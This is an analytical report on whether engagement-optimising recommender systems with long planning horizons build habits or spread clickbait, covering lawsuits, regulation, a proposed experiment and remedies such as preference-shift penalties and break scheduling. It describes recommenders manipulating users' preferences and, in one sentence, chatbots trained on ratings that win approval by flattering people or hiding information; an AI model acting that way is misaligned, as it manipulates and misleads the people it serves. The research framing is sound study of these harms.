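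In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The case, *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.*, was the first of thousands of pending social media addiction cases to reach trial, according to Allcott and colleagues' 2026 brief. The brief also describes the companies as liable for "deliberately" designing addictive platforms, which is a stronger claim than negligence, because a company can fail to take reasonable care without intending to addict anyone. Even if a company's staff did intend to addict users, that would not show that its recommender had learned to do so.

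Lawmakers have disagreed about which part of an app to restrict. New York's SAFE for Kids Act requires parental consent before a platform may show users under 18 an algorithmically curated feed or notify them about one between midnight and 6 a.m. Senator Josh Hawley's SMART Act, a bill introduced in 2019, would have banned features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and limited use to 30 minutes a day by default. Australia's 2024 law bars children under 16 from major platforms.

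| Action | Change to the recommender | Change to the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on TikTok, February 2026 | Adapt it | Disable infinite scroll over time; effective breaks, including at night |
| Commission on Meta, July 2026 | Make it less engagement-oriented | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default; effective breaks |
| Commission on TikTok, November 2026 | Rely more on explicit preferences; stop using viewing time | Make user controls easier to find and use |
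| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | No curated feeds for minors without parental consent | No notifications to minors about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without parental consent |
| SMART Act (proposed in 2019) | – | No infinite scroll or autoplay; default limit of 30 minutes a day |

None of these measures mentions a planning horizon. A platform could comply with the SMART Act's ban while still using a recommender that plans months ahead. It could also shorten the horizon to a single clip without changing anything the Commission objected to in February.

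### Other explanations for overuse

The interface, which staff choose, can encourage overuse under any ranking, including a chronological feed that involves no learning. Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, where someone might decide to stop, and autoplay makes continuing the default.

Notifications are harder to classify. Staff decide whether an app uses them, but at Facebook, as described earlier, a reinforcement-learning algorithm set their timing. The Commission lists notifications and the recommender as separate features. If an algorithm with a long planning horizon sets the timing, a rule against night-time notifications would restrict the algorithm as well as the interface.

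Myopic ranking is another possible cause, since it can build habits as a by-product. The Twitter study and the Commission's November finding fit this explanation well.

People may also overuse apps because of their own tastes and weaknesses. In the survey that accompanied the payments experiment, using social media and using smartphones were among the five activities that people most often said they did too much or too little. The other three were exercise, saving for retirement and healthy eating, which people struggled with long before recommenders existed. Similarly, Milli and colleagues cite studies which found that users often reach extreme political channels on YouTube through external links and subscriptions, so at least some of them were looking for such channels. Researchers had earlier suspected YouTube's recommender of leading people there.

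A recommender that builds habits to increase later use would also produce overuse, use that persists after payments end, and a demand for time limits, so the payments experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. They can also all be true at once. For example, a tempting clip keeps someone up later if the next one starts automatically, and a system that plans ahead would gain more from users who already find it hard to stop.

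Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that make people want to allow themselves more use in future from those that make them want to restrict it, though both increase time spent. They call for more research on which features have which effect. Researchers could also ask which effect a longer planning horizon has.

### A test of the horizon

To separate these explanations, a platform could randomly assign users to a chronological feed, a feed from a one-step ranker that maximises watch time for each clip, or a feed from a ranker that maximises total watch time over several weeks. Within each group, half the users would keep the usual interface, and the other half would get one with regular stopping points and no notifications.

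The platform would then offer everyone the same hard-to-override time limits and record how much their use fell. The table shows how this measure of overuse should change under each explanation, starting from the one-step ranker with the usual interface.

| Main cause of overuse | Switch to the chronological feed | Switch to the long horizon | Add stopping points, remove notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
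| Interface | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| Myopic ranking | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Users' own tastes | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Planning by the recommender | Little change | Rises | Depends on whether the plan uses notifications |

If the long planning horizon increased overuse only among users who still got notifications, the recommender would probably be using the notifications to build the habit. The platform could then examine the notifications directly, for instance to see whether the system had begun sending them at a fixed hour.

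Besides self-control, which the limits measure, the test should measure clickbait and regret. For clickbait, independent raters could compare titles with contents for a random sample of the items each group saw. For regret, the platform could show users a few clips they watched the day before and ask whether they would choose to watch them again. Under Carroll and colleagues' hypothesis, the long-horizon group would see fewer misleading items than the one-step group but show more overuse. If misleading items became rarer and overuse stayed level, a longer horizon would appear to reduce clickbait without that side effect, at least for that platform and horizon.

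After several months, the platform should move everyone to the one-step ranker and keep recording their use. Suppose the long-horizon group had been using the app for 10 more minutes a day than the one-step group. That gap should close almost at once if better clips caused it, but slowly if a habit did. At the fading rate estimated above, a habit would leave a gap of about 6 minutes after three weeks and 4 after six.

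A slow decline alone doesn't show harm, because people can form habits they are glad of. If a feed had led someone to enjoy chess videos, their use would follow the same curve. The decline would be evidence of addictive use only if it came with greater demand for limits or more regret.

Each ranker in the test must train only on logs from its own group. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, described earlier, a click predictor learned a planner's strategy from the planner's logs, so with shared data the one-step group might get habit-building sequences too. Staff should also not adjust the rankers during the test based on how many users return, because that would give even the one-step ranker a longer effective horizon.

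The long-horizon ranker also needs enough time to learn. If finding a plan takes several rounds of retraining, and each round needs weeks of data to capture later rewards, a null result after one month would mean little. The platform should first check that this ranker has raised total watch time over several weeks. If it hasn't, it has failed to learn, and the test can't show what a successful long-horizon recommender would do.

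The number of users a test needs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose, for illustration, that daily use varies between people with a standard deviation of 100 minutes. A platform would need about 80,000 users in each group to detect a difference of 1 minute a day at twice its standard error. With 1,000 people in each group, a study could detect a difference of about 9 minutes, or somewhat less if researchers adjusted for how much each person used the app beforehand. Large platforms can easily run the larger test. Outside researchers can recruit enough people for the smaller one, but they can't change a platform's discount factor.

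Even a large test would not measure how creators adapt to a new ranking or how users draw in their friends. Allcott and colleagues note that if one person's use increases other people's, self-control problems affect the whole population more than their estimates suggest. Assigning whole countries or regions to different horizons would capture more of these effects, but would leave far fewer units to compare.

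None of the experiments in this report assigned users to different horizons with the same reward and then measured regret, self-control and use after the treatment ended. Pinterest's tests of session rewards come closest, because the control group's ranker predicted only immediate engagement. But those tests lasted three to four weeks, the longer horizon extended only to the end of the session, and the published results mostly measured engagement and return visits. Pinterest could run part of the missing experiment by extending its next such test to several months, offering both groups time limits, and moving them to the same ranker at the end.

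## Ways to remove the incentive and where they fail

Changing the horizon may only replace clickbait with habit-building, so a platform that wants neither has to change something else. It can base the reward on users' opinions as well as their clicks, penalise the recommender for changing users, or train it so that changing them earns no reward. It can also let a different version of the user judge the recommendations, or limit use directly. Most of these remedies work better against one of the two harms than the other, and some make the other worse.

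### Asking users what they thought

A platform can ask people whether a video was worth their time, or give them a button to see less of something. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop about such signals, with 18 participants from seven major platforms, three universities and an institute. It concludes that the signals have a lot of unrealised potential for platforms and society, but that limited data and complex trade-offs make them hard to use at scale. This conclusion is based on practitioners' opinions rather than an experiment.

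Survey answers can remove the advantage of clickbait even at H = 1. In the earlier storm example, 12 of every 100 people click on the misleading title and 5 on the accurate one. Suppose 10 per cent of those who open the misleading video are glad they did, compared with 80 per cent for the accurate one. The platform adds w to the reward for each glad viewer and subtracts w for each other viewer. Per 100 showings, the misleading video then earns 12 − 9.6w and the accurate one 5 + 3w, so the accurate one ranks higher once w exceeds about 0.56. Misled users' answers are fairly trustworthy here because they answer after learning what the video contained.

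The difficulty is getting enough answers. If the platform asks after one view in 1,000 and one person in five replies, a video with 100,000 views collects 20 answers, and the estimated share of glad viewers has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. A platform would probably train a model to predict people's answers from their behaviour, and let the recommender maximise the predictions. If that model has learned that people who watch to the end are usually glad, it will also predict satisfaction for a video that shows the promised footage only in the last minute.

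With addictive use, the recommender's incentive depends heavily on what the survey asks. In the earlier example of tolerance, a year of heavy use lowered a user's rating of an evening with the app from 11 to 8, and of an evening without it from 10 to 4. If the survey asks how good the evening was, this user's answers fall, and a far-sighted recommender trained on them has an incentive to avoid building the habit. If it asks how much the app improved the evening, the answers rise from 1 to 4, and the recommender has an incentive to build the habit.

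The timing of the question also matters. A user who answers at midnight, between clips, may praise a clip and the next morning regret watching it. But most people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment chose to set limits on their own use, so many addicted users can probably report their overuse if they are asked about next week rather than the last clip.

With a survey, the recommender can also influence the person who fills it in. Carroll and colleagues (2024) show that scoring recommendations in retrospect can reward manipulation even at H = 1. Bob, from the earlier conspiracy example, would score being left alone at 10, but if exposure converted him, he would score that exposure at 100. Carroll and colleagues see the same weakness in chatbots that learn from people's ratings, which can win approval by flattering people or hiding information.

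Some researchers infer users' feelings from behaviour instead of asking about them. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,000 users over 30 days. The system normally ranks videos by predicted engagement, but switches to a reinforcement learner when a user's negative mood persists. The learner's reward combines engagement with signs of emotional recovery. Jain and colleagues report that the simulated users recovered better and had steadier moods, and that the system retained engagement well.

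Their labels make this hard to accept as a remedy for addictive use. They sorted the simulated days into clusters and labelled consistent viewing with a lot of interaction "happy", and a lot of scrolling with little watching "stressed". A sharp drop in engagement also counts as stress, so the system might treat someone who deliberately cut down as needing help and try to restore their old level of use. Watch time and scrolling time are among the strongest predictors of next-day happiness, and these predictors feed into the learner's reward, so a platform that calculates a wellbeing reward from engagement can end up rewarding engagement twice.

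### Penalising changes in preference

Carroll and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating, before deploying a recommender, how it would change its users, and then training it to change them less. They represent a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, u_t, and an item as another list, x_t. The item's value to the user is the dot product u_t·x_t, which is large when the item matches the user's preferences.

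Logs record users' choices but not their preferences, so the researchers assume they know how preferences lead to choices. They assume that the chance of a user picking an item from a list grows exponentially with its value to that user. A neural network reads a user's past lists and choices and produces a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. This distribution and the next list are used to predict the next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match what people chose.

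To test a new recommender, the researchers have it show a list to the model. They draw a choice from the model's prediction, add it to the history and repeat. After many runs, they can estimate how preferences would develop under a recommender that no user has seen.

They then need a standard for judging the change, and they use two kinds of "safe" preferences. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picks at random, which they call natural preference shifts. (They would have preferred to know how people's tastes develop with full access to all content and complete control, but no such data exist.) If a user's engagement with a set of items is high only because their preferences have moved away from the safe ones, the items will score badly under the safe preferences. The penalised recommender therefore maximises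 the sum of

u_t·x_t + ν₁(u₀·x_t) + ν₂(u_t^random·x_t)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of the two safe standards. In the experiments all three terms had equal weight.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can check estimates of real people's preferences against the true values. They represented each preference as a direction on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. Users with preferences around 80 or 270 degrees made more predictable choices, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences toward those angles. They trained the network on 7,500 interaction histories of ten steps each. On new histories, it predicted preferences about as well as an exact calculation using the simulation's true rules.

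The table shows total scores for recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, initial preferences | Same items, natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

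Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender pushed users strongly towards one region of the circle. The items it got them to choose had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. The one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both safe standards.

The penalty reduced engagement by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The plain one-step recommender scored 5.71, so in this simulation a platform that adopted the penalty would give up a little more engagement than it had gained by looking ahead.

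A real platform would have to train and evaluate its recommender on an estimated model of users, which Carroll and colleagues also tried. On the true simulated users, the resulting penalised long-horizon recommender scored 15.52 in total and the unpenalised one scored 3.36. The estimated model ranked the two correctly but gave the unpenalised recommender 7.17, more than double its true score. It also put that recommender's score under natural preferences at 1.48, when it was actually −1.83. The estimates were thus most inflated for the recommender that did the most harm. A platform could use them to choose between two systems, but a rule such as "deploy anything that scores above zero" would have approved the more harmful one.

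The researchers deliberately built a setting that rewards manipulation, and they caution that real preferences probably change in more complicated ways. The preferences they model also summarize what someone would choose now, which may differ from what the person wants in the long run.

#### Clickbait and habits under the penalty

The penalty can backfire if a platform applies it to trust. Suppose a trusting user gives 10 for news and 12 for clickbait, as before, but disillusionment is mild, so a disillusioned user gives 9 for news and 8 for clickbait. Over ten steps, clickbait throughout earns 84 and news throughout earns 100, so an unpenalised long-horizon recommender shows news until the last step. The two safe standards both use the trusting user's values, because the user starts out trusting and would naturally have stayed so. Trusting users fall for misleading titles, so both standards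 value ten clickbait items at 120 and ten news items at 100. Adding them brings clickbait to 84 + 120 + 120 = 324 and news to 300, and the recommender shows clickbait at every step.

Carroll and colleagues designed the penalty for preferences, and a platform could leave trust out of it. The penalty would then do nothing about clickbait, so the platform would need another remedy.

It is better suited to habits. Suppose a user without a habit gives plain content a score of 5 and habit-building content a score of 3. One habit-building item creates a lasting habit, after which the user gives such content 9 and plain content 2. Over ten steps, building the habit scores 84 and showing only plain content scores 50. If both safe standards describe the user without the habit, the totals become 144 and 150, so the recommender shows plain content. But if the habit raised the score to 10 instead of 9,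 building it would total 153, more than the 150 for plain content, so the platform has to choose the weights with some idea of how strong a habit could get.

The random baseline may also hide some of the harm. A random feed mixes a few excellent clips with many dull ones, and this pattern may itself encourage a habit, as discussed earlier. The baseline would then include that habit as natural, so the penalty would not apply to it.

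### Hiding the user's changes from the learner

In 2022, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed path-specific objectives, which are meant to remove any incentive to change users. Designers name the part of the user that the recommender shouldn't be rewarded for changing, such as preferences. They estimate how it would have developed under a default policy and reward each recommendation as if it had developed that way. For example, if a cliffhanger makes someone keener to watch tomorrow, the recommender gets no reward for the extra minutes they watch.

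A recommender trained like this has no incentive to give up viewing time now in order to build a habit, but it can still build one by accident. In the earlier habit model's illustrative figures, a tenth of the habit fades each day and each unit of it adds 0.05 minutes of use. A tempting clip that holds someone for 10 minutes a day before any habit forms will then hold them for 20 in the long run. The recommender gets no credit for the extra 10 minutes, but it shows the clip anyway because the clip holds people longer than the alternatives even before a habit forms.

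This accidental harm is the weakness discussed earlier. Carroll and colleagues point out that unintended changes don't appear to be harmless in Farquhar and his co-authors' own simulated recommender.

Hiding changes in the user's trust from a recommender can do more damage than having it ignore the future. In the original clickbait example, a disillusioned user gives 4 for news and 1 for clickbait. To stop the recommender from profiting by changing trust, the designers reward it as if the user were still trusting. Ten clickbait items then appear to be worth 120 and ten news items 100, so the recommender shows only clickbait. Its actual clicks are worth 12 + 9 × 1 = 21. A one-step recommender would have switched to news after the first item, for a total of 48.

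Designers could hide users' habits from the recommender but leave their trust visible. A long-horizon recommender would then still lose reward when people stopped believing its titles, but would gain none when they became hooked. This looks like the most promising version of the idea because it deals with the two harms separately. But when someone opens the app more or less than expected, the platform would have to tell how much of the difference comes from trust and how much from habit, and both appear in the logs as a change in later clicks.

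### Choosing which version of the user should judge

Hiding a change means letting an unchanged version of the user evaluate the recommendations. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives that differ in whose evaluation they use. The clickbait column of the table follows their results. The habit column applies the same objectives to the ten-step example above, whose numbers are invented.

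| Objective | Who scores the items | Clickbait example | Habit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user as they are at each step | News, then clickbait at the last step | Builds the habit |
| Final reward | The user as they are at the end | News | Builds the habit |
| Initial reward | The user as they were at the start | Clickbait | Plain content |
| Natural shifts | The user as they would have been under inaction | Clickbait | Plain content |
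| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each step, but the recommender may not alter how they develop | News | Plain content |
| Myopic reward | The user at each step, with later steps ignored | Clickbait until the user is disillusioned, then news | Plain content, unless the habit already exists |
| Privileged reward | One version of the user that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
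| ParetoUD | All versions, none of whom may be worse off than under inaction | News | Plain content |

The trade-off between the two harms reappears here even when the horizon stays the same. Final reward relies on the user's judgment at the end. It avoids clickbait because the user is disillusioned by then, but it builds the habit because a user with the habit is hooked by then. Initial reward and natural shifts avoid the habit but choose clickbait, because they rely on the judgment of a user who hasn't yet learned that the titles are misleading. Users know more about misleading titles later on, but they may also be less free where a habit is concerned.

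The scores in the habit column measure engagement, so a hooked user counts as approving of whatever they can't resist. If the scores came from a survey about next week's use, and the user regretted the habit, final reward would stop favouring it. The choice of judge is therefore connected to the choice of what to ask. A platform that sends its surveys a month after the recommendation has in effect chosen something close to final reward.

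Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid both harms. The constraint in the former has to cover the user's state after the last item, or the system could end with clickbait, since the user's disillusionment would come too late to matter. ParetoUD also allows some changes to the user that constrained real-time reward forbids. Suppose someone scores language lessons at 6 and idle browsing at 5, and after a month of lessons scores them at 9 and 5. ParetoUD allows the lessons because the user prefers them both before and after, but constrained real-time reward forbids them because they make the user a keener learner than inaction would have.

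#### Bob and Diana

ParetoUD also forbids a lot. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI personal trainer whose user, Diana, is tired and scrolling on the couch. While tired, she doesn't want the trainer to nudge her. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and would want them even when she is tired. ParetoUD forbids nudging her because the tired Diana objects. The constrained objective also forbids it, but because a nudge would change her, whether or not she objects. A trainer optimizing real-time reward or final reward would nudge her.

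Diana has the same scores as Bob, the user in the conspiracy example. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any rule that considers only the scores has to treat the two users alike. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not be enough to identify the right choice. They accept that richer data could in principle tell the two apart, for instance by recording that Bob has acquired false beliefs, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant for every kind of influence a social media feed can have.

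For a video platform, this means a daily habit of watching fitness classes and one of watching gossip could produce the same scores before and after. Someone has to decide which habit to encourage, or the platform has to avoid encouraging either.

Both cautious objectives also inherit the faults of whatever counts as inaction. If a platform uses last year's feed as the baseline, and that feed hooked people, the constrained objective requires the new recommender to hook them at the same rate. The comparison also assumes that the designers know how every possible version of a user would score every item. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning this from a large and varied group of people, some of whom are already in the states that others might reach. A platform would therefore have to survey people who are already hooked to learn how a new user might score items after becoming hooked.

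### Limiting use directly

A platform can also keep the ranking's main objective and add a component that interrupts long sessions. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) extended the simulation of habitual and planning users described earlier. Its recommender has two parts. "PutIn" gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. "PutOut" gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one when use is prolonged.

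The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user and compared the PutIn and PutOut pair with a recommender made of two PutIn modules. Under that aggressive baseline, users who found most content addictive usually became addicted, and users who found little of it addictive gradually left the platform. Few settled into a balance of app use and healthier activities. When PutIn and PutOut learned separately, addiction fell and balanced use became more common, but many users eventually stopped using the app.

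Slowing PutIn's learning helped, because PutOut could then keep up. The best results came from paired training, in which feedback to one part also updates the other. Livella and colleagues report that this substantially reduced addiction without sacrificing engagement, and that it still worked with 16 kinds of content instead of 4. They give no effect sizes, so it isn't clear how much engagement a platform would keep compared with an ordinary recommender. Some addiction also persisted under difficult conditions.

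Both parts are bandits, so the simulation treats overuse as a by-product and doesn't test a recommender that plans. A planner might get around PutOut, which penalises long sessions but not frequent ones. The planner would incur little penalty if users opened the app thirty times a day for two minutes each time. The simulation has no titles, so it has no clickbait. PutIn would presumably count a click on a misleading title as an accepted recommendation.

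Saig and Rosenfeld, whose model of burnout appeared earlier, worked out how often an app should suggest a break. Let α be the rate at which a user's visits fall off if nothing draws them back, β the strength with which recommendations draw them back, and p the share of visits on which the app suggests a break instead of showing content. The number of visits is highest in the long run when

p = 1 − 2α/β

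or zero if that is negative. When β is 4α, the app should suggest a break on half of all visits. When β is 2α or less, it should never do so. The users whom recommendations attract most strongly therefore get the most breaks, which is roughly what one would want for people at risk of overuse.

The aim, though, is to increase engagement, and a visit that ends in a suggested break counts as engagement in the model. Suppose a user with β = 4α makes 75 visits a month when no breaks are suggested. With the best schedule, the same formulas give 100 visits, 50 ending with content and 50 with a suggested break. The user sees a third less content but opens the app a third more often. That counts as less addictive use if the user's problem is the hours they lose, but not if it is the constant urge to check.

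Saig and Rosenfeld tested the method on about a million real film ratings, with simulated visits. A learned schedule of breaks raised engagement by 5.98 per cent compared with never suggesting them. A simple rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a certain level raised engagement by 5.74 per cent when the researchers picked the best level in hindsight, but a slightly lower level did harm. Most of the benefit therefore came from suggesting breaks at a sensible point, and learning a personal schedule mainly saved the platform from guessing that point.

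They also warn that someone could use the method to make people dependent. If a break ends just as a reward becomes available, the user learns when to come back, and a system that optimises the timing of breaks for long-term visits might start doing this without anyone intending it. Breaks also don't make titles more accurate. If time away restores a disappointed user's interest, breaks could even make clickbait less damaging to the platform by shortening the loss of engagement that follows it.

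### What the platform earns or loses

Platforms often have a commercial reason to reduce clickbait. In the original ten-step example, showing news throughout earns 100, while showing clickbait followed by news earns 48. A platform that keeps its users for years recovers the clicks it gives up, and may need surveys only to detect a loss of trust that appears in its logs too late. However, a platform whose users have no alternative loses little from their resentment, so it lacks this incentive.

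Successfully reducing addictive use costs a platform money. If revenue is proportional to minutes of use, removing all the overuse estimated by Allcott and colleagues would cost the platform close to a third of its revenue, minus whatever it gained from users who would otherwise have burned out or deleted the app. When a remedy is said to reduce addiction without reducing engagement, it therefore matters which measure of engagement was used. Breaks, for instance, would raise revenue for a platform that sells an advertisement per visit and lower it for one that sells an advertisement per clip.

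The platform could lose even more under the cautious objectives. If they permit only the baseline policy, and that baseline is a chronological feed, the platform loses any extra time users spend because of engagement ranking, which did increase time spent on Twitter.

A company that accepts such losses alone also risks losing users to a competitor that doesn't, which is one argument for rules that bind every platform. Platforms could also charge users for tools that limit their use. People in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were willing to give up $4.20 on average to have the time-limit tool for three weeks. The tool cut their use by 22 minutes a day, so they valued it at about 55 cents per hour avoided. A platform that earns less than this from an hour of use could, in principle, make more by selling the limit.
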